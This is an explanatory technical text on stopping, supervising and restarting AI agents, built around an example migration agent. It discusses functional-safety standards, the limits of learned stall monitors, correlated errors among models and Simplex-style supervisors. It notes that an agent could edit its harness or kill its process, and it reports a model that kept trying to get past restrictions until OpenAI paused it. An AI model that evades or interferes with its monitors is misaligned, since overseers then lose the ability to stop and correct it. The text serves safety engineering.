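Restarting a failed run from the right step can improve its chance of success, but finding that step takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues resumed failed runs from many intermediate points to measure where the chance of success fell, which took an average of 331 continuations per run. Restarting where they measured the drop raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step that language models picked as the first mistake lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08. At about two-thirds of the steps these models picked, the agent's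 chance of success hadn't dropped.

In the migration, the new run would start from the validated records and receive the edited conversion rule as an unverified suggestion.

These studies measured success and cost, but not harm. The coding agents worked on disposable copies of a program, so a failed run left nothing behind. The migrating agent, however, may have emailed customers, and a new run can't undo that. The finding that an agent should usually continue therefore applies to runs that can do little damage. If an agent has begun to delete records, the expected harm of the next step can outweigh any saving from letting it finish.

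### Luby restarts

Some programs finish much sooner on average if they are restarted at fixed intervals, without any check on their progress. A Las Vegas algorithm, for example, always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time. Suppose such a program finishes in 10 steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise needs 10,000. If it runs to the end, it takes about 8,000 steps on average. If it restarts after every 10 steps, it needs five tries on average, or 50 steps.

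That calculation requires knowing how the running times are distributed. As Srinivasan and colleagues note, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out in 1993 both the best schedule for a known distribution and a universal one for when it is unknown. The universal schedule runs the program for these lengths, in some chosen unit:

*1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …*

Under this schedule, each time an agent completes two runs of the same length, its next run is twice as long. If the shortest run is 20 steps, the first seven runs are 20, 20, 40, 20, 20, 40 and 80 steps. Most runs are short, to catch quick successes, but longer ones recur in case the task needs them. On average, the total time is at most the best possible schedule's time multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that time.

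Luby restarts help when runs on the same task vary greatly in length, some succeed quickly, and restarting uses few resources. Coding agents often don't meet the last two conditions because they spend many steps exploring before they can solve anything. If the chance of success per step is constant, as in the stopping rule above, restarting gains nothing even when it uses no extra resources, because a new run has the same chance at each step as the old one.

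Restarts also can't help if every run meets the same obstacle, such as the 30-character column. A new migration run might do better if the first was spent on accented letters that weren't the problem, because the new run would start without that mistaken theory.

The schedule never ends by itself, so on an unsolvable task the agent would restart forever. The stopping rule can limit the number of runs if *h* and *c* refer to a whole run. Suppose *q* is 0.6, each run solves a solvable task half the time, a run costs $6 and success is worth $40. After one failed run, the probability that the task is solvable is 0.43 and the next run has an expected value of $8.57, so the harness should try again. After two failed runs, the probability is 0.27 and a third run has an expected value of $5.45, which is less than its cost, so the harness should stop.

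## Why learned components break the assumption of random, detectable faults

The stopping rule makes the simplifying assumption that every attempt at a solvable task has the same chance of success. The formula for the probability of failure on demand similarly assumes that a shutdown valve has the same chance of failing in every hour. Functional safety also assumes that automatic tests can detect many failures, and that a backup will usually work when the first device has failed. These assumptions are reasonable for valves and relays, but much less so for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote.

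The agent is a learned component, and part of the mechanism that stops it may be one too. Suppose the company adds a second language model to the migration. Every five minutes, this model reads the agent's log and judges whether the run has stalled, and if it has, the harness halts the run. This stall judge could catch an agent that keeps trying new bad ideas, which a check for repeated calls would miss. Before relying on it, the company needs to know how often the judge will miss a stall, whether anyone would notice, and whether a second judge would catch what the first one missed.

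### Why a model's errors aren't random

Valves fail because of corrosion, fatigue and dirt, so their past failure rate is a good guide to their future rate under the same conditions. A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't wear out, although the computers that store them do. A stray particle can also flip a bit in a computer's memory, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, cites research in which such errors had little effect on deep neural networks.

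A model's mistakes mostly come from systematic faults left by its training, and every copy of the model has the same faults. In an installation with 25 valves, one may stick while the other 24 still work. But if a model misreads a certain date format, all 500 agents that use it may start making the mistake on the day a supplier adopts that format.

Language models usually pick each word by sampling from a list of likely ones, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and a retry sometimes works. But this randomness doesn't make errors independent. Suppose the stall judge misses 10% of stalls. If each run had an independent 10% chance of missing any given stall, the harness could run the judge three times, halt if any run detected a stall, and miss only 1 stall in 1,000. If the judge instead always misses one kind of stall, and that kind makes up a tenth of all stalls, running it three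 times still misses 1 in 10.

Real agents are somewhere in between. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of the 150 coding tasks. If its failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, then even at a failure rate of 50%, which is higher than its real one, it would be expected to fail all eight attempts on only one task in 256, or fewer than one of the 150.

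### How IEC 61508 deals with software

Ordinary software doesn't wear out either. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is why safety standards set no target failure rates for it. Given the same input and internal state, a program always produces the same output.

IEC 61508 instead relies on strict development methods. Engineers write down the safety requirements, trace each one through the design and code to a test, and follow coding rules.

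This approach needs a specification that engineers can trace. A learned component has training data instead, which contains examples of correct behaviour but does not define it. ISO/IEC gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian on the road. It is hard to list every case this covers, such as a person in a wheelchair. The stall judge has the same problem, because an instruction to halt the run "if the agent is stuck" does not define "stuck".

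In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) list the development activities that learned components adversely affect. The table applies some of them to the migration.

| Activity | Ordinary stall check | Stall judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour | "Trip after three counts with no newly validated record" | No complete list of inputs and correct answers |
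| Trace a requirement to the implementation | A reviewer can find the line that compares the counts | Nobody can point to the weights that mean "stuck" |
| Test the internal structure | Tests can exercise every branch | The model has no branches that correspond to kinds of stall |
| Make a change | Retest the changed part and whatever depends on it | Retest everything, because retraining can change any answer |

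The change in the last row causes trouble even when it is an improvement. In ordinary software, engineers can usually test each protective measure by itself. But if they retrain the stall judge on logs of agents that wait forever for a lock, it may get better at recognising those agents and worse at recognising one that keeps changing a column back and forth.

The standard's methods still suit the code around the model. ISO/IEC considers coding standards applicable to the libraries that run a neural network but very difficult to apply to the network itself, while black-box testing works for both. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), a guide by British engineers, concludes that developers will have to use other kinds of safety argument where the standard's methods fall short.

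### Estimating a failure probability anyway

One such argument is statistical. The inputs that trigger a model's faults vary, even though the faults themselves may be fixed. If the stall judge misses every stall that involves a date format, and these make up 2% of the stalls it meets, its failure probability from this fault is 2%. That figure is usable as long as the mix of stalls stays the same. Kläs and colleagues think this approach makes particular sense for learned components, because some faults will probably remain after development and good methods exist for estimating how often inputs trigger them.

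Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose counting this probability toward the limit on random failures. If a stop may fail on 1% of demands and its other parts already account for 0.4%, the stall judge may miss at most 0.6% of stalls. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above, but Braband and Schäbe point out that the entry concerns systems that use it to correct their own faults. They consider a learned component that performs the function itself a different case.

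A test can show whether the judge meets its target. If it misses a share *p* of stalls, the probability that it catches *n* stalls in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence, which is roughly:

*p ≈ 3 / n*

By the rule of three, if the judge catches all of 300 test stalls, the company can be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than about 1% of stalls. Showing that it meets the 0.6% target would take 500 stalls without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

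The test stalls have to be a random sample of those that occur in use. Three hundred copies of the long-surname stall, each with a different name, provide little more evidence than one. But a random sample may contain very few of the worst cases. If 1% of stalls involve an agent that deletes records, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. ISO/IEC suggests including more tests of rare events with severe consequences. If the judge catches all of 150 ordinary stalls and 150 dangerous ones, the bound on its miss rate is 2% for each kind. The engineer then has to weight the two results by how often each kind occurs in practice.

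Even a good sample covers only the conditions that the company knew about. Kläs and colleagues handle the rest by assuming the worst, which is that the component always fails outside the scope of the tests. If *s* is the share of inputs outside that scope, then:

*probability of failure ≤ p × (1 − s) + s*

One example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 test images, that allows fewer than 149 misses. Some inputs may fall outside the intended scope, because the car drives into France or Germany redesigns its signs. If 0.05% of inputs do, the tests have to show a miss rate of at most about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. Developers can't measure this share, *s*, by testing alone, so they estimate it from records of past use and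 expert judgement.

This correction is probably much larger for agents. If 5% of stalls come from tools or tasks that the tests left out, the bound after 300 perfect trials is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 6%, and more trials of the same kinds can never bring it below 5%. The mix of stalls also depends on the agent, so a new version of its model can make the results outdated even if the judge stays the same.

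### Very low failure rates

The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a million hours, a system has to run for about three million hours without a failure.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | About 340 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | About 34,000 years |
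| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 340,000 years |

Braband and Schäbe give the same 300 million hours for SIL 4 and note that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) had already argued that testing cannot establish rates this low. They also rejected two shortcuts, because models that extrapolate from the faults found and fixed so far still need too much testing, and experiments cannot confirm that several versions of a program fail independently at such low rates.

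Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If you start with no particular expectation about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

A large fleet shortens the wait. A thousand agents running day and night accumulate three million hours in about four months. But the provider may replace the model before then, and the count would have to start again. The hours also provide less evidence if all the agents do similar work.

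Both of these 1993 papers are about ordinary software, so the same statistical limit applies to a stop made of ordinary code. But engineers have other evidence for such a stop, because they can review every path through a fifty-line program that counts validated records and revokes a password. For the stall judge, they have little besides test results. Tests can support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 stall in 100, as the migration's specification requires, and with a lot of effort perhaps fewer than 1 in 1,000. Tests can't support the lower failure rates that engineers expect of an emergency stop for every agent at once.

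### Mistakes that pass every check

Hardware self-tests compare a device with something known. A controller can tell that a sensor has failed if its signal is outside the possible range, and it can detect damaged memory by recomputing a checksum.

An agent's wrong decision may look completely normal. Suppose the old database stores each customer's status as a number, and the agent decides that 3 means "closed" when it means "payment on hold". The conversion runs without an error. Every status in the new database is a permitted value, the number of records is right, and the agent explains the rule clearly and confidently. If the validation test compares only names and addresses, all 10,000 records pass and the progress measure reaches its maximum. Nobody notices the error until someone who knows the old codes looks at the data or a customer complains about a closed account.

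ISO/IEC warns that classifiers often fail silently, with incorrect but confident outputs. It describes looking for such errors by checking whether an input differs from the training data, whether an output crosses a known boundary, or how uncertain the model is. These checks would not help much here, because the number 3 is not unusual, "closed" is a permitted value, and the model is confident. ISO/IEC also notes that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs have many dimensions, and that a model's confidence needs careful calibration before anyone can read it as a probability.

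The company lacks a test oracle, a source of information that determines whether a test has passed. For names and addresses, the old database is the oracle. For status codes, it could be a page of documentation or a former employee. For the stall judge, it would be a person who reads old logs and marks where each run stopped making progress. Such labels are expensive, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them, such as whether an agent that spent an hour reading files was stuck.

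Comparing two models' outputs can reveal errors without labelled data, because when the models disagree, at least one is wrong. However, ISO/IEC warns that this testing is likely to miss relevant scenarios if both models were trained on the same data.

The lack of a reference also undermines diagnostic coverage, which is the share of the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect. To calculate it for a valve, engineers list the ways the valve can fail, estimate how often each occurs, and work out which the self-test detects. Nobody has such a list for a language model. If the company plants 100 faults in test runs and its checks find 90, it has measured 90% coverage of those faults, but that figure doesn't account for faults nobody thought of.

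ISO/IEC partly addresses this problem with a fault model, a simplified description of what can go wrong. Many causes lead to similar errors, so engineers can describe the errors without understanding every cause. They ask what would happen if each part of the system did too much, too little or the wrong thing. For machine learning, the parts include the data sets and the training process as well as the model.

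Applied to the stall judge, this gives a short list:

- The judge gives no answer, or answers too late.
- It gives an answer that the harness can't read.
- It reports a stall when the agent is making progress.
- It reports progress when the agent has stalled.

A timer and a format check detect the first two failures. The third causes a false stop, which someone will probably notice. The fourth is the dangerous one because it looks exactly like the correct answer for a healthy run. The easiest self-tests to build therefore cover the least important failures.

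### Errors that models share

Adding a second judge to an unreliable one helps less if both miss the same stalls.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the test inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Multiplying the versions' failure rates therefore gives too optimistic a result, though the experiment doesn't show that using several versions is useless.

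Independently developed versions can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each of two judges misses 5% of easy stalls and 55% of hard ones, and 10% of stalls are hard. Each judge then misses 10% of all stalls. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both judges miss the same stall in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3%, of cases. That is more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all stalls.

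Language models can also be expected to share errors, because providers train them on much of the same public text and often with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

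*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Geiping and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance between accurate models. Both studies are from early 2025 and used mostly question-and-answer tests. They don't show how often two current models would miss the same stall in an agent's log, but they are a good reason not to assume that the models' errors are independent.

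For the migration, suppose the company runs two stall judges and halts the run if either reports a stall. Each misses 100 of every 1,000 stalls. If the misses were independent, both judges would miss about 10 stalls, or 1%. Now suppose that 30% of each judge's misses are stalls that both miss for a common reason:

1. Both judges miss the 30 shared stalls.
2. Each misses another 70 of the remaining 970, and by chance about 5 of these are the same (70 × 70 / 970).
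3. Together they miss about 35 stalls, or 3.5%.

The second judge still removes almost two-thirds of the misses. But a third judge with the same weakness would cut total misses only from 35 to just over 30, while reducing the shared misses from 30 to 15 would cut the total to about 22. Extra judges also cause more false stops, because any judge can halt the run.

The company can measure how much the judges' errors overlap by giving both the same 300 known stalls. If their errors are independent, they will have about three misses in common. If they share 30% of their misses, they will have about ten in common. Butler and Finelli's objection to such experiments applies to programs that almost never fail, but these judges fail often enough to test.

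To reduce the overlap, ISO/IEC recommends using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that a simultaneous failure of three or more redundant learned components could count as a "safe fault", the car industry's term for a fault that needs no further protection. This holds only if the components fail independently, and a company that rents its models has little control over that because it can't choose what its providers trained on, even if it uses several. It can control what each monitor looks at. A judge that reads the log and a query that counts validated records are much less likely to miss the same stall than two judges reading the same log.

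### What TR 5469 recommends

Some functional-safety standards forbid AI outright, and most don't mention it. In TR 5469, ISO/IEC offers a way to decide which uses the existing methods can cover. It first sorts the technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review it using existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards cover only part of what is necessary, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest.
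- **Class III:** No known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

One system can contain components from several classes. The library that multiplies the matrices may be in Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III. ISO/IEC doesn't classify language models specifically. A general-purpose model whose training data the company has never seen would be hard to justify as Class II.

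The second question is what the technology does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The stall judge, if its answer halts the run |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make decisions automatically | A model that flags odd log entries for an engineer |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A model that helps to write the stall check |
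| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | The migrating agent, whose stalls determine how often the stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent in a sandbox, separated from the harness and its data |

When ISO/IEC published the report in 2024, it knew of no adequate methods for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, because the safety function doesn't depend on the AI. This gives the company a strong reason to separate the agent from the mechanism that stops it. If the agent can edit the harness's settings or the records that the stall check counts, the agent isn't at level D.

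For Class II, ISO/IEC sees two routes to verification. Engineers can try to extract rules from the model that a person can understand, which is generally the harder route, or they can examine how the developers built and tested it. The second route includes four questions about the test data, which could read like this for the stall judge:

1. Does every kind of stall in the hazard analysis appear in the tests?
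2. Do the tests cover the reasonable variations of each kind, such as different databases and tools?
3. Are there enough tests, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the judge's answer stay the same when the log changes in a way that a person would consider irrelevant?

The fourth can reveal problems without an oracle. If an engineer rewrites the agent's reasoning in a log to sound more cheerful but leaves the tool calls and results the same, the judge's answer shouldn't change. The engineer can run this test on thousands of old logs without knowing which of them contain a stall.

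ISO/IEC also points out that "validation" in machine learning is a check during training that helps developers decide when to stop training, while in functional safety it means showing that the finished system meets its safety requirements. A provider's statement that it has validated a model may therefore provide no evidence that the model is suitable for use in a stop mechanism.

### Ladkin's criticism

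Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes AI systems too narrowly. TR 5469 describes a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. According to TR 5469, the algorithm is much like an ordinary software library, so engineers can often check it with the methods of IEC 61508.

Ladkin compares this with the NF-15B, a NASA research aircraft whose neural network was meant to let the pilot keep flying normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. The network is inside the controller, which sends commands to the aircraft rather than answering queries about it. Wrong commands may make the aircraft do something dangerous. The part that TR 5469 treats as ordinary software therefore contains both the learned behaviour and much of the danger. Ladkin adds that TR 5469 never defines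 "algorithm", although the term is central to its description and IEC's vocabulary has two definitions.

TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example, as Ladkin acknowledges, so a generous reading might include commands. His point about where the danger lies is harder to answer. His paper excludes language models, but his distinction is useful for them. The stall judge resembles the system ISO/IEC describes, because the harness sends it a question and receives an answer. The migrating agent is closer to the NF-15B's controller, because its output is an action that changes a database.

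This affects how much an engineer can verify. Ladkin thinks an engineer verifying a model that answers questions needs to know which questions the system will ask and whether the model answers them accurately. The stall judge gets one question about the logs of one kind of job, so the company can test it on a few hundred examples. The agent's situation changes with every action it takes, and nobody can list the situations in advance.

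### The next standards

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are now drafting a technical specification that will set requirements, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, Part 1 of TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI that helps develop safety functions. Engineers are supposed to use it with the existing standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

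The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also remains in force. The third edition's software part reached the final approval stage at IEC on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. IEC's listed changes to the hardware part include new requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. Until these documents appear, a company can build a stop from ordinary code under the current edition, but it has to make its own safety case for a stall judge.

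## The separate supervisor that carries out the stop

The company can still use the stall judge if it doesn't rely on the judge to catch every stall. The judge can be allowed to trigger a stop but not prevent one, while a supervisor made of ordinary code counts validated records, enforces the hard limits and carries out every stop. The supervisor is separate from the agent, watches the run and has the authority to end it. If the judge misses a stall, the supervisor's checks still apply, so the safety case has to cover only the supervisor's code.

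A harness can be the supervisor only if the agent can't interfere with it. A coding agent that runs under the same user account as its harness could edit the harness's settings or kill its process, even by accident. The supervisor should therefore have its own account and credentials, and preferably its own machine.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a design, called Simplex, for safely using a component that nobody can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a sorting problem. Engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, always sorts correctly, but they can't prove it for a faster one. They can still use the faster one:

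1. The fast program runs in its own virtual machine and can only rearrange the items. It can't change, add or delete any.
2. A timer limits how long it may take.
3. A simple check goes through the result once to confirm that the items are in order.
4. If the fast program is late or the check fails, bubble sort does the job.

The result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program. In the worst case, it arrives a little later than it would with bubble sort alone.

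An aircraft's controller is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one, so Simplex uses a weaker test. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, a switching rule predicts the state it would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable from that state, the command goes through, even if it isn't the best one. Otherwise, the rule rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

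Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The switch therefore has to happen while recovery is still possible, just as a supervisor should halt the migration while it can still be rolled back.

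Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify.

| Property | In Simplex | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one or the switching software | The agent can't edit the supervisor or the records it counts |
| Timeliness | The simple component runs within its time limits | The supervisor still gets computing time when the agent's jobs overload the server |
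| Fault tolerance | The simple component works despite every fault the engineers have assumed | The rollback works even if the agent has locked the table or changed its columns |

### Switching and limiting in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes similar designs for systems with learned components. It gives three options, which engineers can combine: a monitor that switches to a backup without AI, a supervision function that restricts what the AI can do, and several learned components that vote. Voting is the weakest option for language models because they often make the same errors.

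The backup can be another controller or a "null action", such as switching off the power. For an agent, the null action is to refuse every further tool call. The monitor may itself use AI, but engineers then have to show that it is independent enough of the component it watches. In a system with momentum, the monitor must also switch to the backup while a safe state is still within reach. The same applies to a mail queue, which keeps sending after the agent stops, so a supervisor watching the queue should trip while it can still delete the queued messages.

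A supervision function, or "safety cage", runs continuously instead of waiting for a fault. In the migration, it could be a gateway between the agent and its tools that allows inserts into the new database, refuses deletions, and lets through one welcome email per customer. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI only imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. If the gateway allowed only the conversion rule that an engineer had already written, the agent could never fix the surnames.

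Limits on single outputs also work badly when danger builds up over time. Reading one customer's record is harmless, but an agent that reads all 10,000 and writes each to a public folder has published the database, even if every call was permitted. Control engineers deal with this kind of problem by calculating a set of states that the system can't leave as long as its commands stay within a limited range. An agent's gateway can at least keep running totals.

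### Why an agent rarely has a simple fallback

The 777 has a simple controller that can do the same job adequately, and its engineers understand flight well enough to predict where a command will lead. Open-ended digital work usually has neither advantage. If a simple program could finish the migration, the company wouldn't need the agent. A supervisor also can't generally predict what a shell command will do, because the command can start any program on the machine.

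For most agents, the only fallback is therefore to stop. A 777 on its secondary controller can still reach an airport, but a halted migration remains unfinished. The supervisor can't complete the job, and it can limit the damage only if stopping is safe. The ambulance dispatcher described earlier is an exception because it has a simple rule to fall back on.

The sorting example applies to agents better than the aircraft example does. The agent can convert copies of the records in a separate database while ordinary code compares them with the originals. The live service switches to the new database only if the copies pass. If they don't pass by the deadline, the company keeps using the old database, which is slow but proven. This works when a task's completion is easy to check and the agent can work without real consequences. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email has no such check,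 and its emails go to real suppliers.

### A stop, step by step

Suppose the supervisor finds that the count of validated records has been stuck at 6,200 for too long and begins a category 1 stop.

1. **Block new actions.** The supervisor first writes "stopping" to storage that survives a crash. Otherwise, if it crashed and restarted halfway through, it might treat the run as healthy. The gateway then refuses all new tool calls, including requests to start sub-agents or schedule jobs.
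2. **Settle the actions in flight.** Some calls passed the gateway just before it closed. The supervisor gives them perhaps 30 seconds to finish and cancels the rest. A batch inside a transaction rolls back by itself, but the supervisor logs a cancelled request to the billing provider as having an unknown outcome.
3. **Halt sub-agents and scheduled jobs.** The supervisor works through the register of everything the run has started. A sub-agent may have launched another one seconds earlier, so the supervisor repeats this until a complete pass finds nothing running.
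4. **Withdraw credentials.** It revokes the agent's logins and closes any open sessions. This also stops a program that ignored the previous step, at least on the systems where it needs a login.
5. **Confirm the safe state.** Using its own login, it rolls back what it can and runs the five checks. If one fails, it reports the run as "halted, not safe", which calls for a faster response than an ordinary stop.
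6. **Latch the stop.** It marks the run as stopped in a way that only an authorised person can clear.
7. **Notify a person.** It sends the handover record and repeats the alert until somebody acknowledges it. If the first engineer doesn't respond, it tries the next.

In a category 0 stop, the supervisor withdraws credentials right after blocking new actions and doesn't wait for calls to finish. The clean-up could hang in either kind of stop, so a timer should move the supervisor on to the last two steps after a few minutes, because an engineer can deal with a half-cleaned database only if she knows about it.

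### A supervisor for warehouse robots

A stop command can also get lost. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a proposal from Amazon Robotics for robots that carry goods among warehouse workers at up to 2 metres per second. In one scenario, radio interference blocks an emergency stop. The baseline robot has no way to acknowledge commands, so the loss goes unnoticed and the watchdog doesn't trip. Under the proposal, the robot must acknowledge a safety command within 10 milliseconds, and the supervisor resends it up to three times if it doesn't. A supervisor for agents could require the same acknowledgement from each sub-agent, within seconds instead of milliseconds, and kill any that still don't answer after the command is resent.

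Negri derives the supervisor from a hazard analysis called STPA, which looks for commands that would be unsafe if they were missing, early, late or applied for too long. It can find hazards that arise even when no component has failed. For example, if 50 robots work in a system designed for 20, the response time might rise from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot would then travel 36 centimetres before it reacted, instead of about 4. A supervisor that checks 500 agents in turn could slow down in the same way.

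The proposed supervisor sits between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It has three parts:

- A monitor watches for unfamiliar inputs, gradual loss of accuracy, delays and failing sensors.
- A state predictor estimates the risk a little way ahead.
- A decision engine chooses a response, which can be a change of mode, a lower speed or an emergency stop.

The baseline robot can only carry on or stop. With the supervisor, it would slow to half a metre per second or less within two seconds of an unfamiliar input. An agent might similarly be limited to read-only access, or need a person's approval for every write. Either limit would be useful when an alarm is doubtful, because imposing it by mistake would do less harm than stopping the agent by mistake.

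This design was still in development as of March 2026. Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month trial with 120. Negri lists all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but without those trials the figures are only targets.

### When the supervisor itself fails

A crashed supervisor can't stop the agent, and the agent's work looks the same without it. If the agent could keep running after the crash, the company might discover the crash only after a stall had gone unnoticed for days. The agent should therefore be able to act only while the supervisor is working. Expiring credentials can enforce this, as they do for the watchdog timer.

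The supervisor has to renew the credentials as the last step of a completed check. If a separate part of the supervisor renews them every minute, it may keep renewing them after the part that counts records has hung. The supervisor also shouldn't renew them when a check can't reach the database.

With ten-minute credentials, the agent can run unsupervised for up to ten minutes after the supervisor crashes, and the engineer has to include that time in the deadline calculation. Shorter-lived credentials reduce that time but halt more healthy runs whenever the network drops briefly. A crashed supervisor can't clean up, so the database has to close expired sessions and roll back open transactions itself, and another system has to raise the alarm.

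Under this arrangement, a supervisor crash causes false stops. A supervisor that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and all its agents stop with it. A standby can take over, but if it runs the same code, a single bug may crash both. A bug that makes both misread the record count is more dangerous than one that crashes them, because they will keep renewing the credentials of a stalled agent instead of halting it.

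### Latching and restart

A latched stop stays in force after the condition that caused it has cleared. Suppose the supervisor halts an agent because 90% of its queries fail. The halted agent sends no queries, so the failure rate drops to zero. Without a latch, a supervisor that checks only current readings would let the agent resume, and the failures would start again. Negri's analysis includes a similar hazard, in which a robot moves off when its perception confidence recovers, while a person is still 0.8 metres away.

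Many servers run a program that automatically restarts any process that exits, which could undo a stop within seconds. The latch also has to prevent this, so the agent's start-up code should check it. The latch should be stored where the agent can't write to it.

In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that relatively little work had been done on switching back to the advanced controller. Permanent takeover is tolerable for an aircraft that can land on its simple controller, but the company still needs its records moved after the agent is stopped.

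The decision to restart has to come from outside the agent, because the agent's judgement is least reliable after a stall. An engineer can check whether anything relevant has changed, such as the width of the surname column. Clearing the latch should permit a new start but not trigger one, just as releasing an emergency stop button doesn't set a machine moving. The new run then gets fresh credentials, and the supervisor checks that the databases are still in the state recorded at the handover.

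Some restarts don't need a person. If a run stopped because the model provider had an outage, ordinary code can confirm that the service is back and that the databases haven't changed, then restart the run once. If the run stops again, the code can leave it to an engineer.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stop and restart for a whole model. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI was testing it with limited internal access. OpenAI paused access after observing unwanted behaviour that earlier evaluations had not revealed. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

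Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because actions that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

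OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since it had restored access several weeks earlier. These are the company's own findings and include no figures, so they show that the method can work in practice but not how reliable it is.

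Here a person decides whether to restart, as it should be, but that person is the user, who wants the task finished. If most alarms are false, users may get into the habit of clicking "continue". OpenAI describes its first version as deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Monitoring many agents

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or passes it to a person. According to the paper, the need for this monitoring grows with the stakes, with how hard the actions are to reverse, and with the agent's freedom in using tools and memory. The need is high for the migrating agent on all three counts,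 because it handles personal data, can send emails and can run any command.

The September 2025 report makes recommendations and doesn't describe a system in use. Partnership on AI's *Agents of change* describes the report as the first publication from a monitoring framework still in development. Another Partnership on AI report finds that today's agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records that monitoring requires.

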